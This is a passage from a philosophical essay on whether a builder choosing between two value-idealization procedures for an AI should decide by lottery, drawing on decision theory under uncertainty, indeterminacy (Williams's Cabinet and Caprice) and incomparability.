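| S | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Even lottery | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both rules still need a common scale, and they agree only because the example is symmetrical. If D scores 20 on v2, the lottery that maximizes the worst expected value gives S a two-thirds chance and is worth 6⅔ at every credence. The lottery that minimizes the greatest regret gives S a one-third chance, because missing D's 20 points would now be the larger loss. A chooser who randomizes out of caution therefore has to decide whether to guard against low expected value or against regret, and the odds depend heavily on which she chooses.

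### After the coin has landed

Suppose she tosses the coin and it selects S, which has a worst expected value of 3 and a possible regret of 10. She would be in the same position if it selected D. Either way, her rule ranks the selected option below another toss, so she should keep tossing unless something prevents her. The figure of 5 described her prospects before the toss, and she can benefit from it only if she judges the whole plan in advance and then binds herself to the result.

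Economists have argued about this since 1961, when Howard Raiffa suggested that people who dislike ambiguity should want to randomize. Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015) show that a dynamically consistent person, roughly one who sticks to her earlier plans as events unfold, will be indifferent to randomizing before the uncertainty resolves. She can still strictly prefer some randomizations after it resolves.

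The order matters when a coin is used to hedge against ambiguity. *Randomize at your own Risk* describes an experimental subject who bets on an event in one decision and against it in another. A coin then determines which decision counts. She has an even chance of the prize whether or not the event occurs, so the coin removes the ambiguity completely. But this argument relies on the uncertainty being resolved before the coin is tossed.

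The choice between S and D doesn't meet this condition, even if one valuation is already correct, because the chooser doesn't know which it is and may never find out. After the toss, she has a procedure but the same vague credence as before. If she could learn the correct valuation before tossing, she wouldn't need the coin.

*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) goes further and predicts that some people who dislike ambiguity will also dislike randomizing in advance. The toss doesn't equalize their payoffs across the possible states of the world, and it gives them more ambiguous events to think about. The extra thinking is probably minor with S and D, since anyone who has thought about whether v1 is correct has also thought about v2. It could be greater with a dozen procedures, each depending on a different open question about human psychology or ethics.

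A builder could still commit herself to the result of the toss, for instance by making it irreversible. This is coherent, but she would need a reason to care more about the worst case before the toss than after it. She would have one if an opponent could learn her plan and then choose the valuation that made it go badly, because the opponent could not exploit even odds. But the truth about how to idealize values does not depend on her plans.

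### Risk aversion and breaking ties

Risk aversion can count against tossing a coin even between options that the chooser ranks as exactly equal. Doody's *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* derives this from Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. To value an option under this theory, one starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For a risk-averse person, the weight might be the square of the probability, so a one-in-four chance of an improvement would add only a sixteenth of the improvement's value.

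Doody's example has two bets on a horse with a 25% chance of winning. One bet pays 4 if the horse wins and 2 if it loses, and the other pays 1 if it wins and 3 if it loses. Each has an ordinary expected value of 2.5. The risk-weighted values are also equal:

- The bet for the horse is worth 2 + (1/4)² × 2 = 2.125.
- The bet against the horse is worth 1 + (3/4)² × 2 = 2.125.
- A fair coin toss between the two bets is worth 1 + (7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)² ≈ 2.03.

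So the chooser may take either bet, but by her own theory she shouldn't toss a coin to decide between them.

With S and D at even credence, this effect disappears. Each procedure gives her an even chance of 10, as does a coin toss between them, so all three have a risk-weighted value of 2.5. But if she is choosing between S and a safe hybrid that scores 2.5 on both valuations, the two options again have equal risk-weighted value, while a coin toss between them has a value of only (3/4)² × 2.5 + (1/4)² × 7.5 = 1.875.

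Doody presents the result as an objection to Buchak's theory, not as advice against tossing coins. The two horse bets and the toss between them all have the same variance, a common measure of risk, so it is hard to see what risk the toss adds. The theory also has strange implications when one choice leads to another. Suppose that one door leads to a choice among the two bets and $2.125 in cash, and another door leads to $2.0625. A risk-averse chooser who expects to pick at random behind the first door values it at only $2, so she takes the second, although she prefers every option behind the first to $2.0625.

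She could avoid this by settling on a complete plan and keeping to it. Doody replies, following Johanna Thoma, that someone who does this consistently will end up acting almost exactly like an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Risk aversion provides no argument for a lottery here, because a lottery can be worse than both of its options if Buchak's theory is right, and the averaging argument still holds if the theory is wrong.

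### When randomizing helps an agent

People and animals behave randomly, and engineers often improve their programs by adding random noise. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) asks whether acting randomly is ever rational for an agent who could otherwise maximize expected utility, and finds two good reasons to do so.

One reason to randomize is a lack of time to think. A footballer taking a penalty can't work out a reliable probability that the goalkeeper will dive left, and choosing a side at random guarantees an even chance of sending the ball the other way. With more thought he might find something better, but he has to kick now. Icard's principle is that an agent should randomize when it has no further opportunity to think and the best-looking option involves randomizing.

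The more surprising reason is limited memory, which can justify randomizing even if thinking takes no effort. In one of Icard's examples, a driver will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads. Each sign has a 10% chance of a patrol officer, a ticket costs 20 units, and wear on the car compounds, so stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K. With a single sign, the driver should stop, since stopping costs 1.1 and running the sign has an expected cost of 2. With 35, the best plan is to stop at 32 and run 3, but a driver with no memory of earlier signs can't carry it out. He can still do better than always stopping, which costs about 28.1, by running each sign with a probability of 0.1, which has an expected cost of about 27.4. The plan that requires memory costs about 27.1.

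Icard also describes a learner with only two mental states that has to guess whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. Without randomness, the best such learner guesses 99% until it sees the first tail, then guesses 90% forever. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, and barely better than chance by 500. If it instead has a small chance of returning to its first guess whenever it sees a head, it is right at least 77% of the time after any number of tosses above a few dozen. These random returns let it recover from a wrong guess, which it doesn't have enough memory to do otherwise.

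Neither reason applies well to a one-off choice between S and D. There are no earlier choices to remember, and no later evidence that a random change of mind could exploit. If the AI did choose a new procedure every year, it could keep a record. A more realistic problem is that a builder might face a deadline without a probability she could defend. Even then, the lottery would look best to her only if she already accepted something like the worst-case rule. The footballer, by contrast, may take many penalties, and his even chance guarantees how often he will send the ball away from the goalkeeper.

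Icard sets aside cases where opponents can learn the agent's strategy before acting, and cases where people value randomness for its own sake, for example because it seems fair. Both could matter to someone building an AI for everybody. Groups that stood to gain from S or D might try to influence her reasoning, and a public draw with fixed odds would be harder to sway. This would be a good reason to use a lottery, but it would be based on the risk of political influence rather than on her uncertainty about v1 and v2.

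### Dividing control instead of drawing lots

A lottery gives each theory a chance of getting everything, but sometimes one can give each theory a share. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with Jane, who is giving away her fortune. One theory she finds plausible favours deworming pills for distant children and another favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences. If she maximized expected choiceworthiness instead, she would usually have to give everything to one cause. In their example, she has 60% credence that deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens and 40% credence that the reverse is true, so she would give her whole fortune to deworming.

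If the AI's resources could be divided like Jane's fortune, with 60% under S and 40% under D, and if each score rose in proportion to the share, the result would be 6 points on v1 and 4 on v2. The 60/40 lottery gave these figures only as averages, whereas here people would actually get them. Division may also have the highest expected value if the first resources under a procedure do the most good. For instance, if each score rose with the square root of the share, a 60/40 split would be worth about 7.2, against 6 for S alone. The best split would then be about 69 to 31, so this argument supports dividing the resources, but not in proportion to credence.

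Division can also be much worse than either option alone. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, partly blocking both kills them all, and blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. In another example, Jane is torn between a theory that favours funding fertility treatment and one that favours funding contraception. If she splits the money, the two programmes cancel out, whereas malaria nets would do some good according to both theories.

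They therefore treat the theories as traders in a market. Each theory's representative owns a share of the resources in proportion to Jane's credence in that theory, and the representatives make a deal whenever both gain from it. Suppose each representative values spending all the money on its own cause at 10 points, on the opposing cause at −10, and on malaria nets at 3. An even split between the opposing causes is worth 0 to both, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

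Control over an AI's values probably can't be divided as cleanly as money, land or computing power. Many of the AI's most important decisions would concern rules that apply to everyone, such as whether to allow a dangerous technology, and 60% of a ban may have little value on either valuation. If two systems with different aims governed the same people, they could spend much of their effort undoing each other's work, as in the fertility case. Dividing control by person would avoid this where people's lives don't affect one another, but D requires people to deliberate together, and Yudkowsky's warning that such an arrangement could not be reversed would apply. Dividing control by subject, with S for private matters and D for shared ones, looks more promising. But that is a hybrid procedure, and its merits would depend on its score, not on the proportions of the split.

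Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two versions of their theory for choices that can't be divided. In one, each representative holds a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the chooser's credence in the view they represent, and the representatives can make deals before the draw. In the mineshaft case, the chooser is evenly split between a view on which a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's and a view on which it matters a quarter as much. An even lottery over which shaft to block is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second, while blocking neither is worth 16 and 8. Since both views favor blocking neither, the representatives agree to do that whoever wins the draw.

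But if the representatives can't agree, the lottery decides. Someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of having to push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In the second version, the chooser does whatever the lottery would have been most likely to select. The argument for this version is that a theory of action under uncertainty should recommend a definite action. The authors leave open which version is better. With 60% credence in v1 and no deal available, the chooser would run a 60/40 lottery in the first version and choose S outright in the second.

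Whether a deal is available depends partly on what other decisions are being made. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, on which the choice about the money matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters most. Making each decision separately leads to an even lottery, but making them together allows a trade in which she lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk. A builder might look for a similar trade between S and D and some other feature of the AI, but that feature would have to matter more than the procedure itself on one of the valuations. There may be no such feature, because the choice of procedure shapes almost everything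 the AI does afterwards.

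## Indeterminacy: when no fact settles which procedure is best

If it is indeterminate whether S or D is the better idealization, the chooser could know every relevant fact and still have no answer, because v1 and v2 are both admissible sharpenings. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, makes the strongest case for choosing at random here. But his theory implies that she should not hold a lottery, because he distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to let a device decide.

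### The Cabinet

The main example comes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet, which disrupts his body and mind so severely that no fact settles whether Omega, the man who walks out, is Alpha. Alpha knows this in advance, and he cares only about what happens to himself. A broker offers him a deal in which he pays about $100 now and Omega later receives thousands. This is an excellent investment if Alpha is Omega, but otherwise Alpha would do better to spend the money on a party before he goes in.

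Williams scores Alpha's life up to the Cabinet at −100, the extra years at +100, the riches at +100 and the party at +10.

| Choice | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

Suppose a second machine has a 50% chance of leaving its user unharmed and a 50% chance of replacing them with somebody else. The expected value of investing is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and that of rejecting is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so Alpha should invest. The scores are the same in the original Cabinet, but Alpha has no probabilities to weight them by. There is nothing for him to find out, and he would misdescribe what he knows if he assigned a 50% chance to being Omega.

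### The argument for inconstancy

Williams asks what Alpha would do if he faced the offer many times, with his memory wiped in between and with prizes of different sizes. He describes four patterns:

- Universal Acceptance: Alpha always invests, whatever the prize.
- Universal Rejection: Alpha always rejects, whatever the prize.
- Threshold: Alpha invests whenever the prize is above a certain size, and rejects whenever it is below.
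- Inconstant: Alpha sometimes invests and sometimes rejects, even when the prize is the same.

He then argues for the last pattern by eliminating the others. An earlier draft, *Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams 2013), states the two premises explicitly. One is that personal identity is what matters in survival, so Alpha's self-interest should extend to Omega if and only if Alpha is Omega. The other is that indeterminacy gives no reason to revise classical logic and semantics, on which every claim is either true or false.

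If Alpha ought always to reject, his self-interest does not extend to Omega at all. The first premise then implies that he is not Omega, which contradicts the stipulation that no fact settles whether he is. If he ought always to invest, it follows that he is Omega, which contradicts the same stipulation.

With a threshold, Alpha gives Omega's welfare partial weight. For example, if he weighted the two columns of the table equally, he would invest whenever the riches were worth more than 20, twice the value of the party. Williams argues that the best way to reconcile partial weight with the first premise is to say, as David Lewis did, that "Alpha is Omega" is partly true. The second premise rules out degrees of truth, which leaves inconstancy as the only option.

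Williams offers this as a sketch and warns that other kinds of indeterminacy may call for other responses, but *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (Williams 2016) extends the theory to choices between conflicting values, which would include fidelity and correction. The argument carries over fairly well. A builder who had to choose S however well D scored on v2 would be treating v2 as simply mistaken, and one who applied a threshold to that score would be weighting the valuations as if each were partly true.

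The elimination seems to show that no constant pattern is *required*, but it is less clear that it shows constancy to be a mistake. Someone may reject every offer out of habit while agreeing that investing would have been just as defensible, and her habit doesn't rule out her being Omega.

### Caprice and Randomize

Williams represents Alpha's state of mind as a set of pairs, one for each sharpening. Each pair consists of a complete set of degrees of belief and a complete set of values. On one sharpening Alpha is certain that the riches will be his, and on the other he is certain that they won't. Two rules connect this state of mind to action:

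- Caprice: an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected value on at least one pair in the set. (The name comes from Brian Weatherson.)
- Randomize: if a proportion k of the sharpenings favour one option and 1 − k favour the other, choose at random, taking the first with chance k and the second with chance 1 − k.

Caprice is the weaker rule. It lets Alpha invest every time, reject every time, or even follow a threshold. Williams adds Randomize because he wants a theory that predicts inconstancy rather than merely allowing it.

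S is best on v1 and D is best on v2, so Caprice permits both. If these are the only sharpenings and they count equally, Randomize gives each procedure an equal chance. Caprice also handles the small improvement well. When S+ becomes available, S is no longer best on either valuation, so Caprice no longer permits it. S+ is best on v1 and D is still best on v2, so the improvement does not settle the choice.

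A phrase like "better idealization" probably has many more than two sharpenings, since one could weight fidelity and correction in various ways. Suppose the admissible weights on fidelity run evenly from 0.3 to 0.9. S is best wherever fidelity has more than half the weight, which is two thirds of the range, so Randomize gives S a two-thirds chance. This figure measures how much of the range favours S, whereas in the sortition model it would be the probability that S is right. It also depends on how one counts sharpenings within the range, and a builder might find her method of counting as hard to defend as a choice between S and D. Nor does the figure reflect the stakes. With v1 and v2 as the only sharpenings, D would keep its even chance whether it scored 20 or 1,000 on v2.

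### How one choice binds the next

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the deal. The refund would pay for a mediocre party worth 5 points. Accepting scores +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't, while refusing scores +100 and −100. Accepting is best on the second sharpening, so Caprice seems to permit it. But Alpha could have had +10 and −90 by rejecting the original offer, so investing and then cancelling leaves him 5 points worse off on both sharpenings. If he made each choice at random, with independent even chances, he would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

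Williams solves the problem by having Alpha keep a "score", a list of the sharpenings not yet ruled out. Whenever Alpha acts, he removes every sharpening on which the act was not permissible, then recalculates the odds for later choices from those that remain. When he invests, he removes the sharpening on which he is not Omega, so he must refuse the refund.

The same mechanism may explain how people classify a series of colours. In Williams's model, 99 borderline patches run from nearly red to nearly orange, and there are 100 places to draw the line between red and not red. A person who looks at the first patch has a 99/100 chance of calling it red. Doing so rules out one cutoff, so her chance of calling the next patch red is 98/99. If she has called the first 90 patches red, her chance of calling the 91st red is still 9/10, whereas it would have been 9/100 if she had seen that patch on its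 own. This fits the pressure people feel to go on saying "red". Williams admits that the predicted chances may be too high near the end. There is also evidence that people who finally say "not red" go back and relabel the last few patches, which is hard to reconcile with a model built to keep choices consistent.

Under the score, a builder can choose randomly between S and D only once. Suppose that switching procedures loses her a point on each valuation. If she chose S and later switched to D, she would end with −1 on v1 and 9 on v2, when she could have had 0 and 10 by starting with D. Choosing S strikes off v2, so she has to stay with S. For the same reason, an AI that began with S+ could not drift to D and then to S. But the restriction does more than prevent such losses. The builder must also ignore v2 in every later decision that sets correction against fidelity, even though she had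 no reason to choose S over D.

### Elga's puzzle and making up one's mind

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a problem for the theory. Suppose that Alpha can invest now, reject now, or take a few dollars, worth 1 point, and decide in five minutes. Delaying looks obviously right, because he keeps both options and gains some money. But he knows that he follows Randomize, so if he delays, he will have an even chance of investing. If he is Omega, delaying is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 from investing now. If he isn't, delaying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, worse than the −90 from rejecting now. Delaying is not best on either sharpening, so Caprice forbids it.

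Williams agrees that Alpha should delay, and considers several ways to get that result. One is for Alpha to treat "delay, then invest" as a single option that he can choose now. It would score 101 and −99, and "delay, then reject" would score 11 and −89, so each would beat making the same decision immediately. But in variants of the puzzle the later offer depends on some remote event, such as a vote at the United Nations, and real people don't plan for every such event.

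He finds two positions stable. On the first, each sharpening supplies a complete plan for every situation Alpha might meet, and Alpha only has to act consistently with at least one remaining plan. All the plans begin with delay. The drawback is that Alpha then delays because of the plan, whereas we normally explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires at the time.

The second position is mind-making, which Williams finds attractive but more controversial. When Alpha has to act, he makes a judgement about whether he is Omega, knowing that it is arbitrary. He also assumes that he will act rationally in future. On the sharpening where he is Omega, rationality requires him to invest later, so he is certain that he will, and delaying is worth 100 + 1 = 101. On the other sharpening, he is certain that he will reject, and delaying is worth −90 + 1 = −89. Delaying is now best on both. Once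 he has invested, he really believes that he is Omega, so he has an ordinary reason to refuse the refund. The drawback is that on each sharpening he is certain he will make a particular choice later, even though he knows there is only a 50% chance that he will.

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) tries to explain why a belief with no basis might be acceptable, though it sounds irrational. In one example, a man remembers exactly what he said to Mary at a party, but he was drunk and his words were ambiguous, so it is indeterminate whether he promised to vote for her. He now thinks Fred has better policies. If he votes for Mary anyway, anyone who says he acted wrongly has to claim that he made no promise, which is indeterminate. Williams therefore counts a choice as permissible, for the purpose of guiding action, if it is not determinately wrong. Williams grants that the man may feel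 uneasy, because he now believes he did the right thing, but through a process that could easily have led him to do the wrong thing.

That protection is worth less to someone who builds an AI for everybody. If she chooses S and comes to believe in v1, a neutral observer can't fault her. But many of the people affected may have settled on v2, and their opposite judgement is as well supported as hers.

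Sarah Moss proposed a different account in 2015. On her time-slice view, what a person may rationally do depends only on her current state of mind, and her past choices do not in themselves constrain her. Someone whose beliefs are unsettled has to identify with one precise set of beliefs to act, but she can identify with another set later. Alpha could therefore invest, change his mind and take the refund without being irrational at any point, although he would end up worse off on both sharpenings.

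This better matches how people revise their views on hard questions, and it would let a builder who chose S switch to D if she later saw the matter differently. It is also riskier where an AI has many chances to switch and incurs a loss each time. However, Moss's view does not support using a lottery. If the builder identifies with v1, S scores 10 and an even lottery scores 5, and if she identifies with v2, D beats the lottery by the same margin.

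### Why a lottery is determinately not best

If the lottery selects S with probability p, it scores 10p on v1 and 10(1 − p) on v2. When 0 < p < 1, both scores are below 10, so S beats the lottery on v1 and D beats it on v2. It is therefore determinately true that some procedure is better than the lottery, although neither S nor D is determinately better than it.

| Choice | Score on v1 | Score on v2 | Best on at least one sharpening? |
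|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Even lottery | 5 | 5 | No |
| Hybrid procedure | 8 | 8 | No |

Williams reaches the same result with the Cabinet. The broker offers Alpha a few extra dollars to let a fair coin decide whether he invests. Tossing the coin scores 56 if Alpha is Omega and −94 if he isn't, the same figures that made delaying look bad. Alpha could improve the figures for delaying by assuming that he would choose rationally later, but the coin leaves him no later choice, and it has an even chance of landing either way on both sharpenings. He should therefore prefer delaying to tossing, even though he knows that he will choose at random after the delay and that the two options lead to the same outcomes with the same chances. Williams calls this bias towards deciding for oneself intriguing and puzzling, but sees no argument that it is wrong.

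Choosing randomly is different from choosing to randomize. If two cupcakes are equally good and a friend advises you to choose one at random, she means that you should just take one, not that you should toss a coin. Tossing a coin would be a third option, just as good as taking either cupcake. "At random" describes how you choose, as "quickly" does. A builder who chooses S at random has therefore chosen S, which is best on v1, whereas a builder who holds a lottery has chosen the lottery, even if it selects S.

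Choosing S herself and tossing a coin also affect her later choices differently. If she chooses S herself, she takes a side and rules out v2. Tossing a coin is an attempt to stay neutral, so it gives her no reason to rule out one valuation and keep the other. If the coin selects S and someone then offers to let her switch to D for a fee, her earlier conduct gives her no reason to refuse.

She could presumably toss a coin, look at the result, and then make up her own mind, which would resemble delaying. But the theory forbids her to bind herself to the result beforehand, and that commitment is what makes a public draw hard to manipulate. Although the lottery looks like the neutral choice, it is the only one of the three options that a critic who prefers neither v1 nor v2 can fault, on the grounds that something better was available.

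The result assumes that a lottery has no value of its own. If a public draw were worth b points on both valuations, an even lottery would score 5 + b, and Caprice would permit it only if b were at least 5. A lottery with a 90% chance of S would score 9 + b on v1, so Caprice would permit it if b were at least 1. Someone who cares about public acceptance could therefore justify a lopsided draw more easily than an even one, which is odd if she wanted a draw for the sake of fairness.

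The hybrid's row in the table is harder to accept, though Williams welcomes the ban on compromise. In his example, a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and a doctor can give an excellent expensive treatment, a mediocre cheap one, or none. If the patient were definitely alive or definitely dead but the doctor didn't know which, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on the sharpening that counts the patient as alive and no treatment is best on the other, so the doctor must choose between those two.

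With S and D, this would mean giving up 8 points on both valuations for an arbitrary choice between 10 and 0. Jackson's doctor was right to prescribe drug A even though she knew it was not the best drug. A defender of the ban could correctly answer that she chose it because she didn't know which drug would kill, whereas here there is no hidden fact to guard against, but that difference doesn't make the hybrid look like a mistake.

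The verdict on the hybrid also depends on treating v1 and v2 as the only sharpenings. If a sharpening could give v1 a weight of w and v2 a weight of 1 − w, S would score 10w, D would score 10(1 − w) and the hybrid would score 8. The hybrid would then be best whenever w was between 0.2 and 0.8. Williams refuses to assume that every mixture of admissible states of mind is admissible, so the case for intermediate weights would have to rest on the meaning of "better idealization". The phrase plausibly covers both fidelity and correction, and if it does, the two extremes, v1 and v2, are the doubtful sharpenings.

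Intermediate weights barely help the lottery, which still can't beat the better of S and D at any given weight. If w is exactly one half, all three tie at 5, and Caprice would permit the lottery because it ties for best on that one sharpening, provided no hybrid scores above 5.

### Rival accounts of indeterminacy

Not everyone thinks that indeterminacy needs its own rules for action. The best-known alternative is Timothy Williamson's epistemicism, which holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, the series of patches has a last red shade. How the community uses the word "red" determines which shade that is, and slightly different usage would have moved the boundary, so even a correct guess is too lucky to count as knowledge.

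If epistemicism is true of "better idealization", it is uncertain rather than indeterminate which procedure is best, and the averaging argument against lotteries applies even if no inquiry could reveal the answer.

Williams objects to applying epistemicism to moral words. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Twin Earth where people use "permissible" to guide action and assign blame, as we do, but apply it according to Kant's categorical imperative, whereas people on Earth apply it according to consequences. Visitors from Earth would say that the two societies disagree about what is permissible, not that they are talking about different things. So it seems that even a large change in usage doesn't move the boundary of "permissible", while Williamson's explanation of vagueness requires even small changes to move it. "Better idealization" is a theorist's phrase whose boundary may well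 move with usage. But the builder also wants to know which procedure she ought to run, and the boundary of "ought" looks as stable as that of "permissible".

Williams thinks a more promising way to treat indeterminacy as uncertainty is a view that Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron apply to the future. They hold that it can be a basic fact about the world that nothing yet settles whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, and that ordinary uncertainty is still the right attitude. This view would also make expected value usable again.

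Both versions have trouble with small improvements. At even credence, S+ would break the tie between S and D, but a person who can't decide between S and D usually can't decide between S+ and D either. This objection depends on exact probabilities, so it is weaker if the chooser's credence is vague. It also matters whether her uncertainty is about facts or values. Williams leans towards facts, but he thinks uncertainty about values should not affect what a person ought to do. At even credence, the hybrid would be the right choice if the uncertainty were factual, since it scores 8 against 5, but the wrong choice if the uncertainty were about values, since it is not the best procedure on either v1 or v2.

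Nonclassical theories change logic or the theory of truth instead. On gap theories, which Derek Parfit favoured for some moral questions, an indeterminate claim is neither true nor false. On glut theories it is both. On degree theories it is true to some degree between 0 and 1. These differences can affect what has value. Williams imagines a bower bird that values blue objects and can peck right to create one blue object or left to create two borderline ones. Suppose a blue object is worth 1, and any object counts only to the extent that it is true that it is blue. On a gap theory the two borderline objects are worth nothing, so the bird should peck right. On a glut theory they are worth 2, so it should peck left. On a degree theory it should peck left if each is blue to degree 0.6, since they are worth 1.2 together, but right if each is blue to degree 0.4, since they are then worth 0.8.

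The degree theorist's method, applied to the valuations, averages them using degrees of truth in place of probabilities, so again no lottery beats the better of S and D. Williams doubts that the method extends naturally to trade-offs between values, so these theories also need an account of cases where it remains indeterminate what a person ought to do.

Gap theorists can give usable advice by allowing any option unless it is true that the option is wrong. Glut theorists can do so by allowing any option if it is true that the option is permissible. Both then allow S and D. Neither would allow the lottery, at least in the versions that define truth by sharpenings. On a gap theory of this kind, a claim is true if it holds on every sharpening, and "the lottery is not best" holds on all of them. On a glut theory of this kind, a claim is true if it holds on at least one sharpening, and "the lottery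 is best" holds on none.

But this advice seems too permissive. Suppose someone has promised the bower bird something blue and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. She should surely give it the spoon, yet both theories also allow the fork. Mind-making allows the fork too, though Williams adds that a good moral agent would choose the spoon because that is the only reliable way to act rightly.

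Degree theorists can avoid the problem by choosing the option whose permissibility is true to the highest degree, which Williams considers the best nonclassical approach. This rule selects the spoon. If S is best to degree 0.6 and D to degree 0.4, it selects S, and a lottery comes last because it is best to degree 0. If S and D are best to equal degrees, the rule allows either, but still not the lottery. But the rule ignores stakes, and Williams notes that the corresponding rule for uncertainty fails in cases like the three-drug case. If D scored 20 on v2, the rule would still select S, whereas a degree theorist who weighted the scores would choose D.

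## Incomparability: when any undominated procedure may be picked

If S and D are incomparable, no overall ranking puts either procedure first. Under indeterminacy, the objection to a lottery was that it was determinately not best. That objection is much weaker here, because if v1 and v2 only measure two separate merits, ranking first on one of them does not make a procedure best overall.

### Raz on reason and the will

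*Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot 2008) describes Joseph Raz's view that reason can only identify the eligible options, those that are no worse than any alternative, and that the chooser's will then selects one of them. S is eligible if D is its only rival, but not if S+ is also available. Raz wrote that incomparability marks "the inability of reason to guide our action, not the insignificance of our choice". A builder would be indifferent between two identical copies of S, whereas S and D might lead to very different futures.

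Boot agrees that a chooser may take any eligible option, but he thinks the justification for her choice is incomplete. If S were better than D, she could explain why she chose it, and if the two were exactly equal, she could explain why the choice didn't matter. If they are incomparable, she can defend running S but can't explain why she didn't run D instead. Boot thinks she would have the same problem if S and D were on a par, because parity would change the explanation of the problem without solving it.

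Ruth Chang, who denies that most hard choices involve incomparable options, objects that the will cannot justify a choice between options that really are incomparable. If the builder's desire for S is already among the relevant considerations, appealing to it again counts it twice. If it is a brute desire with no reason behind it, it can justify only low-stakes choices. Raz can fairly reply that the will doesn't need to justify anything, because an eligible option is already justified. The will only has to end the deliberation.

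Boot's point about collective decisions is harder to answer. Someone who chooses between two incomparable careers partly shapes who she is by choosing, so the arbitrariness may even be welcome. A group usually has no consensus and no collective will, so an arbitrary choice can't express its identity in the same way. If a builder chooses between S and D by her own will, she decides for everybody. She could hold a vote, and with only two procedures the majority's preferences could not form a cycle. But Boot thinks the choice would still lack a justification, because a vote doesn't show that the winning side's reasons outweigh the losing side's.

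### What a coin adds to picking

In their 1977 article "Picking and Choosing", Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used "picking" for selecting between options when the agent is indifferent between them, as with identical cans of soup. A shopper doesn't need a coin to pick a can, and if she flipped one, she would still have to pick which can to assign to heads. The builder isn't indifferent between S and D, but she also lacks a reason that favours one over the other, and if she flipped a coin, she would still have to pick which procedure to assign to heads.

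The political theorist Peter Stone argues that lotteries are useful because they keep bad reasons out of a decision. A builder may think she is picking S freely when she is really favouring the procedure her friends designed, or the one more likely to preserve her own opinions. A lottery also keeps out good reasons, so she should first use those to discard ineligible options, such as S when S+ is available. That leaves no good reasons for the lottery to exclude.

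This partly answers Boot's worry about collective choices. The draw gives no reason why people should live under S rather than D, but the builder can say that she didn't impose her own preference on them. She still has some influence, since she decides whether to hold a draw, which procedures to include and what odds to give them. If a choice affects only the chooser, and she has no reason to distrust herself, flipping a coin adds very little.

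### Two rules for permissible choices

Whether the builder may use a lottery at all depends on what makes an option permissible. One rule, which can be called the dominance rule, forbids an option if some alternative scores higher on every valuation. The other, which can be called the top-rank rule, permits only options that score highest, or tie for highest, on at least one valuation. Williams's Caprice is a version of the top-rank rule.

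An even lottery between S and D averages 5 on each valuation. It is five points worse than S on v1 and five points better on v2, and the reverse holds for D. Neither procedure beats the lottery on both valuations, so the dominance rule permits it. The rule also permits S, D and a lottery with any other odds, because raising the chance of S always gains points on v1 and loses them on v2. The rule therefore never requires a lottery. It also doesn't need a common scale, because the calculation never averages v1 points with v2 points.

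As with Caprice, the top-rank rule forbids the lottery if v1 and v2 are the only valuations, and permits it if weighted averages of the two also count, because the lottery ties with S and D on one of those averages. Whether averages should count depends on how strictly one understands incomparability. On a strict reading, no trade-off between fidelity and correction is legitimate, which excludes the averages. On a looser reading, no trade-off is correct, but a reasonable person could adopt any of them. The looser reading doesn't need a fixed exchange rate between v1 and v2 points, because if all weightings are allowed, doubling the v2 scores changes which weighting produces the tie but doesn't remove the tie.

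The dominance rule seems to fit incomparability better. If being top on v1 doesn't make a procedure best overall, it is unclear why a permissible procedure would have to be top on v1 or v2. But the dominance rule can be very lax. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) gives an example with three desserts, judged only on taste and health. An apple pie is the tastiest and least healthy, a bowl of blueberries is the healthiest and least tasty, and a cantaloupe cake is only slightly tastier than the blueberries and only slightly healthier than the pie. The rule permits choosing the cake because neither of the other desserts beats it in both respects, yet someone might reasonably think that no sensible way of weighing taste against health would put it first.

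A hybrid procedure that scores 1 on both v1 and v2 corresponds to the cake. The dominance rule permits choosing it when S and D are the only alternatives. The top-rank rule forbids choosing it, even if every weighted average of v1 and v2 counts, because the hybrid scores 1 on every weighting while either S or D scores at least 5.

### Adding a compromise

Suppose the hybrid is much better and scores 7 on both valuations. It beats the even lottery, which scores 5 on both, so the dominance rule forbids the even lottery. S and D remain permissible, since each beats the hybrid on one valuation. The hybrid also beats any lottery between S and D that gives S a chance between 30% and 70%. More lopsided lotteries lose to a lottery that includes the hybrid. For example, an 80% chance of S and a 20% chance of D scores 8 on v1 and 2 on v2, but a 40% chance of S and a 60% chance of the hybrid scores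 8.2 and 4.2.

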